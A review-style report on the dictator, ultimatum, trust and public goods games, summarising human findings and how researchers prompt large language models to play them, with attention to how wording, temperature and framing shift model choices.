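# Altruism, fairness and trust of language models in economic games

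## Four economic games and how people play them

Economic games are experiments in which people make decisions about money that affect strangers. Participants read a short set of rules, choose privately, and are usually paid according to their own and other people's choices. Behavioral economists have used these games for more than forty years to measure other-regarding preferences, or how much people care about what others receive. They infer these preferences from participants' choices rather than from self-reports. Much of the research uses four games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the trust game and the public goods game. Since about 2023, researchers have also given these games to large language models and interpreted their answers as signs of altruism, fairness or trust.

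Economists interpret a choice by comparing it with what a purely selfish player would do, someone who wants as much money as possible and expects everyone else to want the same. People often depart from that prediction, and they don't necessarily reason badly when they do. List (2007) points out in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* that the prediction combines the assumption that players reason strategically with the assumption that they care only about their own payoff. Game theory itself doesn't specify what people care about.

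### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum with another. A selfish dictator keeps everything. The recipient can't refuse or retaliate, so the dictator has no reason to share out of fear. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, report that researchers therefore regard the game as a pure measure of prosociality.

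Most people give something in the dictator game. In the earliest version in economics, by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), students made a hypothetical choice between splitting $20 equally and keeping $18 of it, and three quarters chose the equal split. Later experimenters used real money and let dictators choose among more amounts. List's summary of those experiments is that usually more than 60 percent of dictators give something, and the average gift is roughly 20 percent of the sum. Engel's *Dictator games* (2011) pooled more than a hundred experiments from 25 years of research and found an average gift of about 28 percent.

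List's own experiment casts doubt on what these gifts mean. He gave every student $5 and each dictator a further $5, which the dictator could share in steps of 50 cents. Of 24 dictators, 17 gave something, and the average gift across all 24 was $1.33. When he gave another group one more option, to take $1 from the other student, only 16 of 46 dictators gave anything. When dictators could take up to $5, only 5 of 50 gave anything, and the average dictator took $2.48.

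If dictators gave because they wanted the other student to have more money, the chance to take some should not have stopped them. List suggests that the social norm depends on which choices are available. When a dictator can only give or withhold, withholding is the most selfish choice, and even a small gift avoids it. When taking is also possible, a dictator who leaves the other student's money alone already looks fairly decent. Selfishness does not explain the results either, since many dictators took less than they could have. In a final group, where all the students had earned their money by sorting mail for a charity, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took.

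Engel's meta-analysis found no significant effect of the option to take. Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, redid the analysis, traced this result to how Engel had coded the option, and found that it significantly reduced giving, in line with List. However, Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, analyzed 39 experiments in which dictators take from the recipient instead of giving, and found that they are more generous when the task is worded this way than in the ordinary game.

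The dictator game separates giving from strategy, but a dictator may give either to benefit the recipient or to respect a norm. Niszczota and Antoniou describe a norm-based theory, in which a dictator who gives less than the customary equal split feels psychological discomfort that grows with the shortfall.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, because something is better than nothing. A selfish proposer foresees this and offers the smallest amount the rules allow.

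Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum game experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) reports that their proposers offered 36.7 percent on average. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, show that play became somewhat harsher with experience. At first, 7 of the 21 proposers offered an equal split. A week later, only 2 did, the average offer fell to 32 percent, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

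Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers. The average offer was 40.4 percent of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2 percent of offers. Larger sums made little difference to proposers. The predicted share they offered fell by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data, measured relative to national income per head.

Whether responders accept depends strongly on the size of the offer. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, report that the equal split is the most common offer and that responders almost always accept offers of 40 to 50 percent, while acceptance drops quickly towards zero below 20 percent. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (2020) found that responders in a large set of classroom games accepted equal splits more often, and more quickly,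 than slightly unequal ones.

A proposer in this game may offer 40 percent out of fairness or because it is profitable. If responders always accept 40 out of 100, the proposer keeps 60. To earn as much on average by offering 20, the proposer would need responders to accept three times in four, and people accept such offers far less often. Güth and Kocher conclude that, given actual rejection rates, proposers earn the most by offering around 40 percent or an equal split. A generous offer in this game is therefore weaker evidence of altruism than the same gift in a dictator game.

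Rejections are easier to interpret than offers. A responder who turns down 2 dollars out of 10 gives up 2 dollars to deprive the proposer of 8, which is neither generous nor good for their combined payoff. Economists explain this by anger at unfair treatment or by inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to reduce the gap between one's own payoff and another's. How low an offer must be to provoke a rejection varies between societies. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* presents data in which almost half of the Kenyan farmers rejected an offer of 30 percent.

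Where the money comes from also affects how people split it. Most experimenters give participants the money, so neither player has a better claim to it. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Güth and Tietz instead auctioned the two roles. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, equal splits nearly disappeared, and responders' shares settled around a third.

### The trust game

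In the trust game, a trustor sends money, the experimenter multiplies the sum (usually by three), and the trustee decides how much to return. In the best-known version, both players start with $10. If the trustor sends all $10, the trustee receives $30 and can keep it all, leaving with $40. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a trustor who expects this sends nothing, so both keep their original $10 and miss the chance of a larger total.

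Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe ran this experiment in 1995. Of their 32 trustors, 30 sent money, $5.16 on average (Futility Closet, *The Trust Game*, 2021). Johnson and Mislin's *Trust games* (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants.

Researchers describe the trustee's behavior by the return ratio, the share of the multiplied sum that the trustee sends back. If the trustor sends *x*, the multiplier is *m* and the trustee returns *y*, the ratio is *y* divided by *mx*. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, take the human average from Johnson and Mislin: 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. (Johnson and Mislin pooled whole experiments, so this spread probably describes differences between experiments, and individual trustees will differ by more.)

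If the amount sent is tripled, the trustor breaks even when the trustee returns one third of the tripled amount. At the average ratio, a trustor who sends $5 gets back $5.58 of the $15 the trustee receives. Trustors therefore make a small profit on average, but lose money when the trustee returns less than a third.

Players in either role can have several motives. A trustor may send money because she expects a return, because she doesn't mind the risk, or because she likes that a stranger receives three dollars for each one she gives up. The trustee moves last, and List describes her as a dictator whose endowment came from the first player. A trustee who returns money may be repaying trust or simply be someone who shares. Cox (2004) tried to separate these motives by comparing the trust game with related dictator games. In a 2026 replication attempt, one of his findings replicated and another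 did not, according to FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

Experimental procedure also strongly influences the human figures, so a "human level of trust" is always the level under a particular set of rules. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier analysis of 84 trust games, Johnson and Mislin attributed about 40 percent of the variance in trust and 30 percent of the variance in trustworthiness to changes in procedure.

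### The public goods game

Group members choose how much to pay into a pot that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally, whoever paid. Take four players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. Each player ends the round with:

payoff = 20 − own contribution + (1.6 × all contributions) ÷ 4

Each token put in the pot becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the four players, including the giver. Each player gets 0.4, so the giver loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 in total. The table shows one player's payoff.

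| Player's own contribution | Each of the others pays 20 | Each of the others pays 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | 32 | 8 |
| 0 | 44 | 20 |

Whatever the others do, the player earns 12 tokens more by contributing nothing, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If all four reason this way, each ends with 20 tokens, though each could have had 32. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that this conflict between individual and group interest arises whenever the multiplier is greater than one and smaller than the number of players. They used the same multiplier with seven players, and if all seven pay into one pot, a token returns only about 0.23 to its giver. The giver then loses more on each token, which makes it risky to compare raw contributions across the two designs.

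People usually contribute part of their money. Contributions typically start fairly high and decline over repeated rounds, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note in their review of the human experiments. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) offered an explanation after asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, and about a third were free riders. In a mixed group, conditional cooperators contribute less when they see others holding back, so the pot shrinks.

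Costly punishment can halt the decline. Fehr and Gächter (2000) let participants see what the others had contributed and then spend their own money to reduce someone's payoff. A selfish player would never punish in a final round, because it costs money and brings nothing back. Participants still punished free riders heavily, and contributions rose. Gürerk and colleagues (2006) let participants choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the human participants in that experiment contributed 18.3 out of 20 tokens on average, and that 92.9 percent of them were in the sanctioning group by the final periods.

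The public goods game mixes more motives than the other three. A player who contributes 10 tokens may want to help the others, increase the total, or match what she expects them to contribute. In a repeated game, she may also contribute out of self-interest, so that the others keep contributing. A single contribution doesn't show whether she is cooperating conditionally or giving unconditionally, but experimenters can distinguish the two by varying what the others contribute.

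### What it means for a language model to play

To have a language model play the dictator game, a researcher gives it a text, called a prompt, that explains the rules and asks, for example, how many of 10 dollars it gives to the other player. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The researcher treats the number in the answer as the model's choice.

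The same prompt can produce different numbers on different runs. How much the answers vary depends partly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the program picks each token. Yan and colleagues set it to 1, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. At a temperature near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token. Researchers run a prompt many times and compare the answers with those of a pool of human subjects. The two sets of numbers can look alike on a chart even though the human choices come from many people with their own habits and histories and the model's answers all come from one system.

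A language model that "gives up" 5 dollars loses nothing, and in most studies there is no recipient. This matters when comparing models with people, because many of the human benchmarks come from paid experiments. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded hypothetical games from their meta-analysis. People also send less when their counterpart is simulated, according to *Trust games*.

In a game of several rounds, the researcher also has to supply a record of earlier rounds, because the model retains nothing between requests. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave each of their seven artificial players the rules, its own record for the last five rounds and anonymous data about the others, then asked for a decision with a written justification. They deliberately did not tell the players what to aim for. Researchers can also ask a model for a prediction instead of a move. Yan and colleagues had models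 imagine being a behavioral economics researcher and predict what share a human trustee would return, and in separate runs they put the models in the trustee's place. The prediction about people and the choice in the game measure different things, even when both are numbers between 0 and 1.

How a model plays also depends on what kind of model it is. Developers first train a network to continue text from a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. Given the rules of a dictator game, a base model may continue with a participant's answer or with the next paragraph of a textbook. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good answers. Nearly all chatbot users talk to a post-trained model. The company or researcher who deploys the model can add a system prompt, a standing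 instruction that it receives before the task. One sentence there, such as "You are a careful negotiator", may change how the model divides the money.

A reasoning model has had additional training to write out its working, in a long chain of thought, before it answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini series alongside models without that training, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all released between 2024 and early 2025. Before stating its contribution in a public goods game, a reasoning model can work out in writing that it gets back less than one token for each token it contributes.

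## Writing the prompt and checking whether the wording decides the choice

A dictator game prompt needs only a few sentences. The one below follows the design in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026). The first paragraph is the system prompt, and the second is the task.

> You make decisions about money. The experimenter has matched you with another player.
>
> You have $100 to divide. Reply with one whole number from 0 to 100: the dollars you give to the other player. You keep the rest. Write nothing else.

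Even a prompt this short involves several choices that could affect the answer, and the researcher has more to make before running it.

### Choices in designing the prompt

A system prompt can easily suggest a character. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* contains two versions of its prompt that differ only in whether they call the decision maker generous or selfish. Researchers who want a baseline leave such words out. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, told seven models only that they were participants in a behavioral experiment and should return a choice without explanation. They left out personas because earlier work had shown that personas skew the answers. A plain system prompt makes studies easier to compare, but the results may not hold for commercial chatbots,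 which often have long system prompts.

The task then has to state the roles and payoffs. Researchers describe the recipient in slightly different ways, such as "another player" or, in the basic version used by Dong, Kunievsky and Evans in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), "another anonymous participant in the experiment". The sums vary widely, from $5 in some studies to $2,000 in others. It's worth testing more than one amount, because the evidence on whether the sum matters is mixed. At least one model has given away a larger share of larger sums in the dictator game. But in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, and a prize ten times larger changed a model's average choice by at most 4.4 percentage points.

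The answer format can also influence the choice, especially if it contains a number. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested this with pre-filled answers. In one of their games, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource, which becomes less valuable the more the group takes. The prompt showed a number as the model's extraction for the round, with a sentence explaining that the model could change it. Showing a number made the seven models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, more likely on average to choose it. This held for all six numbers tested, including 26, which is neither the self-interested choice nor the best one for the group. The effect was weaker when models could choose only 0, 15 or 30, and when the sentence stressed that they were free to choose another number. The same model could follow the number shown under one wording and nearly ignore it under another.

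Some researchers add worked examples (sample games with answers), which are especially useful with base models. But a sample dictator who gives $50 may pull the model's answers toward $50, as a pre-filled value does. Researchers can reduce this risk by taking the examples from an unrelated task, or by varying the amounts and checking whether the answers change with them.

The researcher also decides whether the model should reason before it answers. Dong and colleagues ran every game with two prompts, one asking for the final answer alone and the other for step-by-step reasoning followed by a last line in a fixed format. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and varied the gamble's average payoff. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, switched to the gamble almost exactly where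 its average payoff exceeded the sure amount. Without reasoning, the models' choices often hardly depended on the average payoff. If a model doesn't respond to payoffs in such a simple task, its gift in a dictator game is hard to interpret as a preference.

### Sampling and checking the answers

The effect of temperature differs between models. *Do Language Models Mix?* measured how often three open-weight models chose the less common of two actions under the same prompt. Between a temperature of 0.25 and the highest one kept in the analysis, this share rose from 9.3 to 31.4 percent for Qwen3.8 and from 18.4 to 36.1 percent for Nemotron, but only from 1.5 to 6.9 percent for Gemma 4. The spread of a model's answers therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings, which complicates comparison with the spread among people. Differences between conditions can be less sensitive to temperature.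 In *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), asking models to state their expectations before deciding raised their contributions in every model family at all four temperatures tested, from 0.3 to 1.0.

The number of draws to take depends on the precision needed. If a model gives $50 in half of its answers, 100 draws estimate that share with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10 draws with a standard error of about 16. Montero-Porras and colleagues avoided repeated draws by reading the token probabilities directly. When a model writes 23 as two tokens, they multiply the probability of a 2 by the probability that a 3 follows it. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, the model answers 23 with probability 0.2. This method works only if the probabilities are available and the model answers immediately. Montero-Porras and colleagues therefore switched off reasoning in the GPT models, so their results may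 not carry over to the same models with reasoning on.

A program or a second model must then extract the choice from each answer. Dong and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this. They checked 280 of its extractions by hand and found no errors, and only 196 of about 1.9 million answers yielded no choice. If a model refuses more often under one wording than another, the answers that remain after dropping refusals are no longer comparable, so studies should report the number of refusals.

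Finally, the researcher should check that the model understands the game, for example by asking how much the other player has if the model gives $30. *Nicer Than Humans* provides a systematic procedure for repeated games, which tests whether models understand the rules and can read the record of earlier rounds. It was applied to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all from before 2025. Choices can also reveal confusion. Tak and colleagues asked models to bet on an urn with known odds or one with unknown odds. Olmo 3 7B Instruct largely followed the order in which the prompt listed the urns, which made it seem to have no preference between them. The researchers noticed this because they had randomized the order.

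### System prompts and small changes of wording

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, used a method they call LLM-ABS (LLM agent behavior study) to test how much a model's giving depends on choices like these. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator task by hand and ran each ten times at temperature 1, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. They then changed the system prompt, the amount of money or its unit, keeping the other two fixed.

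One of the eight system prompts was empty, three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant," and four came from real chatbots: DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Einwiller and colleagues gave each prompt to all eight models, so GPT-4.1 mini, for example, played with a system prompt written for Grok. DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini dated from 2025. Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B were older.

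Most models typically split the money equally under every condition. The short system prompts changed little, except in Mixtral. The long DeepSeek prompt made several models noticeably more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama. The Claude prompt had no clear effect. Einwiller and colleagues plot these results without giving the average gift for each system prompt, so it's hard to put the shifts in dollars. They are also inconsistent about two models. They list DeepSeek and Llama among those that became more generous, but elsewhere describe DeepSeek as very close to an equal split in all settings and Llama as not changing significantly across system prompts, so the evidence is clearer for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

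Small changes to the task greatly affected the choices of some models and hardly affected those of others. Claude 3 Haiku stayed near an equal split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answers considerably when the neutral wording changed, gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, and was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". No theory of altruism would predict the difference between "BTC" and "Bitcoin", yet a study that used only one of these words would have reported a very different level of generosity from a study that used only the other.

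In this study, each model also converted its own free-text answer into numbers. Errors in that conversion could make a model look erratic, and Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge that they left out a panel of judges for simplicity. The very short prompt at the start of this section avoids this problem by limiting the answer to a number, but that answer doesn't show how the model justifies its choice.

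### Testing whether behavior carries over to a new description

Dong and colleagues asked whether a researcher who has studied a model under some descriptions of a game can predict its choices under another. They call this behavioral portability. They worked with payoff-equivalent prompts, which describe the same choices and payoffs in different words or stories, and followed the same procedure for each game:

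1. They wrote a basic description and prepared 40 alternatives, mostly with ChatGPT. In one dictator version, the money is a surprise performance bonus. In another, it is left over from a research project.
2. They drew the payoffs at random, for example a dictator's sum between $250 and $2,000, and collected repeated answers to each description at a temperature of 1.
3. They chose some descriptions as sources and fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's choice from the payoffs alone. For the dictator game, the formula predicts the gift from the size of the sum.
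4. They fitted a second formula of the same kind to answers from a description that was not among the sources.
5. They applied both formulas to further answers from that description, which they had set aside, and compared the predictions.

If wording had no effect, the two formulas would agree, apart from chance differences between samples. Dong and colleagues measured the disagreement as a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when no outcome is possible under both.

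In an invented example, a model answers one description of the dictator game ten times. It gives $50 in six answers and nothing in four. Each formula predicts a high or low gift for each answer.

| Actual gift and prediction | Share of answers, formula from other descriptions | Share of answers, formula from this description | Absolute difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $50, high predicted | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
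| $50, low predicted | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $0, high predicted | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| $0, low predicted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The two formulas' average scores can differ by at most this distance, for any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the prediction and the actual gift. Suppose a prediction scores 1 if it is high for a $50 gift or low for a gift of nothing, and 0 otherwise. The formula from other descriptions then scores 0.6 on average and the formula from this description scores 0.8, so they differ by the maximum of 0.2.

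Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma 3 12B and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on seven tasks. The tasks were the four games in this report, a choice between two gambles, a "beauty contest" in which players try to guess a multiple of the average guess, and games in which each player has two choices and a table gives the payoffs. The mean distance was 0.349.

| Task | Mean distance | Change with chain of thought |
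|---|---:|---:|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Two-by-two games | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust game | 0.525 | −0.044 |

Chain of thought lowered the mean distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but raised it in the ultimatum game. The increase was largest for GPT-4.1-nano, at 0.206. Dong and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can make a model more responsive to fairness in a particular story, and 89 percent of the reasoning texts in the ultimatum game used the language of fairness. That language alone doesn't explain the increase, however, because it also appeared in 96 percent of the texts in the public goods game, where chain of thought reduced the distance.

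### What the portability test can support

Dong and colleagues also compared the formulas' typical prediction errors, a more familiar measure of the same predictions, and by this measure the differences look smaller than the distances suggest. Averaged over games and models, the formula from other descriptions had errors about 3 percent larger than the formula from the description itself, and only about 1 percent larger with chain of thought. Even in the ultimatum game, the gap was below 4 percent.

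Part of the reason is how they computed the distance from a limited number of answers. They sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins, with boundaries that depend on the predictions. Suppose the model gives $500 and the two formulas predict $495 and $505. If a boundary falls between those predictions, they count as completely different, although each is only 1 percent away from the model's answer.

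They did not sort the actual choices into bins, which probably inflates the distance in games with many possible answers. A lottery has only two possible answers, so many predictions share the same one. If one of these predictions moves to a higher bin, another can move to a lower bin, and the two changes cancel out. In a dictator game with sums of up to $2,000, far fewer answers are identical, so changes cancel out less often. The three tasks with the smallest distances also have the fewest possible answers, with two in the lottery and the two-by-two games and at most 51 in the beauty contest. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that social situations make models more sensitive to wording.

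Chance also adds to the distance. Two formulas fitted to different samples of answers will differ slightly even if both samples come from the same description. Dong and colleagues don't report the distance for that case, which would have shown how much of the 0.349 is noise. When they replaced the linear formula with more flexible methods, the mean distance rose, to 0.611 for a random forest, which combines many small decision trees. The result therefore doesn't depend on using a linear formula. This doesn't rule out noise, though, because flexible methods can also fit more of the chance variation in a sample.

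A further test by Dong and colleagues gives more direct evidence that wording matters. They predicted the choices from the payoffs alone, then from the payoffs and a label for each description. The labels explained an additional 7.6 percent of the variance in choices without chain of thought and 3.4 percent with it. These figures may understate the effect on generosity because the formulas predict dollar amounts. A dictator who always gives half gives more dollars when the sum is larger, so the size of the sum accounts for much of the variance even though generosity hasn't changed.

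It is also unclear whether a model should ignore the story. Dong and colleagues argue that an aligned model's choices depend only on the payoffs, but they assume an evaluator who cares only about payoffs. People often care about where money comes from, as List found when students had earned theirs. A person might reasonably share leftover project funds more freely than a performance bonus. Without human answers to the same 40 descriptions, the test can't distinguish sensitivity that people share from sensitivity that makes no sense, such as choosing differently when "BTC" is written as "Bitcoin".

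The models were also small or already old when the study appeared in June 2026. Dong and colleagues included one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, which came close to the best of the others. But they tested it only on the lottery, the beauty contest and the two-by-two games, so it remains open whether reasoning models carry their behavior over better in the games about sharing. The evidence on pre-filled answers shows that wording still affects newer models such as GPT-5.4, at least with reasoning switched off.

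*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found smaller effects of wording, using five versions of each of its tasks about values. Across versions, the results varied by 2.5 percent of their average for decisions in everyday scenarios, and by 9.3 percent for a questionnaire in which models described their own values. Language models had made these versions by revising the prompt for clarity, so the situation stayed the same, whereas a new story about where the money came from changes the situation too.

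### Emotional wording and labels

Emotional wording can change a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models to pretend to be a person feeling a particular emotion, then gave them tasks in neutral language. They compared this with adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes while processing text.

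Models that reasoned before answering gave more in the dictator game in the sadness condition than in the neutral condition, under both methods. The sums ranged from $5 to $15. Without reasoning, the effects were weaker and less consistent. In the ultimatum game, most models rejected unfair offers more often in the sadness and disgust conditions. Both results are in the same direction as earlier findings in people.

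The size of such effects is hard to control through wording. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure amount and a gamble, a prompt describing even "mild" fear could make it refuse almost every gamble, however favorable. Adding the emotion to the model's activations changed its choices more gradually but less reliably. The model's written reasoning suggests why the prompts had such strong effects. In one moral choice, Qwen3-4B wrote that it had been instructed to pretend to be afraid, discussed what a frightened person might prefer, and chose accordingly. Responses to an emotional prompt may therefore reflect what the model has learned about emotions rather than a change in how it weighs another player's payoff. Tak and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the ultimatum game, because published studies of emotion in that game may be in the training data.

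Emotional prompts affected earlier models differently. According to the review in *Framing the Game* (2025), GPT-3.5 responded much as people do, especially in bargaining, while GPT-4 played more rationally except when given prompts meant to induce anger.

A label can also influence a choice by suggesting what kind of situation the players are in. Most of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by not cooperating, but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. In *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels had language models play the game under different framings. Montero-Porras and colleagues summarize the result by saying that framing effects can be strong between machines and resemble those in people. Lorè and Heydari varied the relationship between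 the players, for instance a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. They found that GPT-3.5's choices depended heavily on this context, while GPT-4 responded mainly to the structure of the game. Both *Framing the Game* and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discuss their work, in which all the models predate 2025.

It's less clear how labels affect the sharing of money. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the models' core behavior. But their version also called contributions "investments", so it mixed community and market language. A cleaner test would change only one word at a time.

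### Reporting a result over many wordings

Since wording can matter, a researcher needs to sample wordings as well as answers. The uncertainty of an average gift has two parts. If there are *W* wordings with *n* draws each, its standard error is approximately:

standard error = √(*a*² ÷ *W* + *b*² ÷ (*W* × *n*))

Here *a* is the standard deviation of the true average gifts across wordings, and *b* is the standard deviation of individual answers to the same wording. Suppose *a* is $15 and *b* is $10. A hundred draws from one wording give a standard error of about $15, and further draws would barely reduce it. Ten draws from each of ten wordings, also a hundred in total, give a standard error of less than $5.

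This calculation treats the wordings as a random sample of those the researcher cares about, which they rarely are. Versions that a language model writes may all resemble one another and may not be neutral, so Einwiller and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. It also helps to keep simple rewordings separate from new stories, since a different choice in a new story may be a sensible response to a different situation.

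The results should include the overall average and the average for each wording, or at least the range. An invented example is "The model gave 42 percent on average over 20 wordings, and the averages for individual wordings ranged from 28 to 50 percent." With these figures, a reader can tell that a gift of 35 percent under a new wording would not be unusual. Reporting the full prompts, the temperature, the number of draws and the number of refusals allows others to repeat the test.

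To compare two models, a researcher can give both the same set of wordings and check which model gives more under each one. If the first model gives more under 19 of 20 wordings, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the wording, even if the amounts do. If it gives more under only 11, a study with a single wording could easily have found that the second model gives more.

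## Measuring altruism with the dictator game

Models that behave very differently can have the same average gift, even when the average is taken over many wordings of the prompt. Suppose three models each give $30 out of $100 on average. One gives $30 every time, another gives $50 in six answers out of ten and nothing in the other four, and the third varies its gifts between $10 and $50. Researchers therefore need to report the whole distribution, or at least how often a model gives nothing, less than half, exactly half and more than half.

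### Reading the distribution of gifts

Human gifts cluster at a few amounts. In Engel's meta-analysis, about 36 percent of dictators gave nothing, 17 percent gave exactly half and 5 percent gave everything, so the average gift of 28 percent of the money describes few of them. Language models' gifts cluster more heavily at half. Most models favored equal splits in dictator-style games in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Modig and colleagues, 2025), as did most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested.

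When a model gives more to some recipients than to others, a researcher can work out what affects its giving. A model that gives half whatever the circumstances is harder to interpret, because the researcher can't tell whether it is concerned for the recipient or just splits evenly by default.

Researchers can also break the distribution down by wording. A model that gives half in 60 percent of its answers may do so at about that rate under every wording, or it may always give half under six of ten wordings and never under the other four.

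Near-equal splits can be more informative when the sum can't be divided equally. Tak and colleagues used every whole-dollar sum from $5 to $15 and allowed only whole-dollar gifts, so the six odd sums could not be split equally. A dictator with $9 who wants to be about even can give $4 or $5, and the choice shows whether the dictator keeps the extra dollar or gives it away.

### Adding the option to take

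In the usual game, half is also the middle of the range of permitted answers. A model that simply picks a middle number will look fair. List's version, in which the dictator may also take money, separates the two. A prompt for it could read:

> You and another player each have $10. You have also received a further $10. You may give the other player up to $10, or take up to $10 from them. Reply with one whole number from −10 to 10. A positive number is a gift, and a negative number is an amount you take. Write nothing else.

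The comparison prompt leaves out the option to take and allows answers from 0 to 10. The table shows what a model would do under each version if it followed one simple rule.

| Rule | Only giving allowed | Taking also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Earn as much as possible | Gives $0 | Takes $10 |
| Avoid only the most selfish answer | Gives $1 | Takes $9 |
| Pick the middle of the range | Gives $5 | Gives $0 |
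| Make the two totals equal | Gives $5 | Gives $5 |

The second rule is an extreme form of List's explanation for why people give less once they can take. The last two rules produce the same gift in the ordinary version but different gifts in the version that allows taking. Negative numbers may confuse a small model, in which case the researcher can instead ask how much the other player should have at the end.

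### The HSE University study

Shenkman, Parshakov and Matkin, of the Perm campus of Russia's HSE University, tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia on both versions. They published the results in 2026 in the *Journal of the New Economic Association*. According to the Russian news site Rambler, the models gave 41 to 68 percent more than people did when they could only give. When the models could also take, they took 29 percent less often than people did, and in smaller amounts.

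These percentages are relative to what people give, so they make the models' gifts sound larger than they are. Rambler puts the usual human gift at 28 to 30 percent of the sum. If that was the benchmark, the models gave between about 40 and 50 percent on average. A model could average 40 percent by giving 40 percent every time, or by giving half in four answers out of five and nothing in the fifth. Neither Rambler nor the Российская газета report *Нейросети значительно охотнее человека готовы помочь с финансами* (2026) describes the distribution of gifts or identifies the human experiments the researchers used.

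A second study by the same group shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In *Гендерные различия в игре диктатора* ("Gender differences in the dictator game"), Parshakov, Paklina and colleagues (2026) had five models divide $10 while playing participants from twenty profiles. The models were GPT-5, Grok-4, YandexGPT 5 Pro, GigaChat 2 Max and Qwen3-235B. Across 1,000 decisions, they gave an average of $3.57 as men and $4.18 as women. The study compared these amounts with an experiment by Eckel and Grossman (1998), in which men gave $0.82 and women $1.60. The models therefore gave 4.4 times as much as the human men and 2.6 times as much as the women, although as shares of the sum their gifts were close to the likely figures in the ten-model study.

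The two studies also rank the models differently. In the ten-model study, Qwen was among the most generous, and Grok was among the five closest to people, along with Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama. In the study with profiles, Grok-4 was among the most generous and Qwen3 among the least. Different model versions or the profiles could explain this, but the mismatch is a reason not to describe a whole family of models as generous.

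In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models at several stakes and also found large differences between them. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes. They borrowed their design from a high-stakes ultimatum experiment, so the comparison with people probably concerns ultimatum offers more than dictator gifts.

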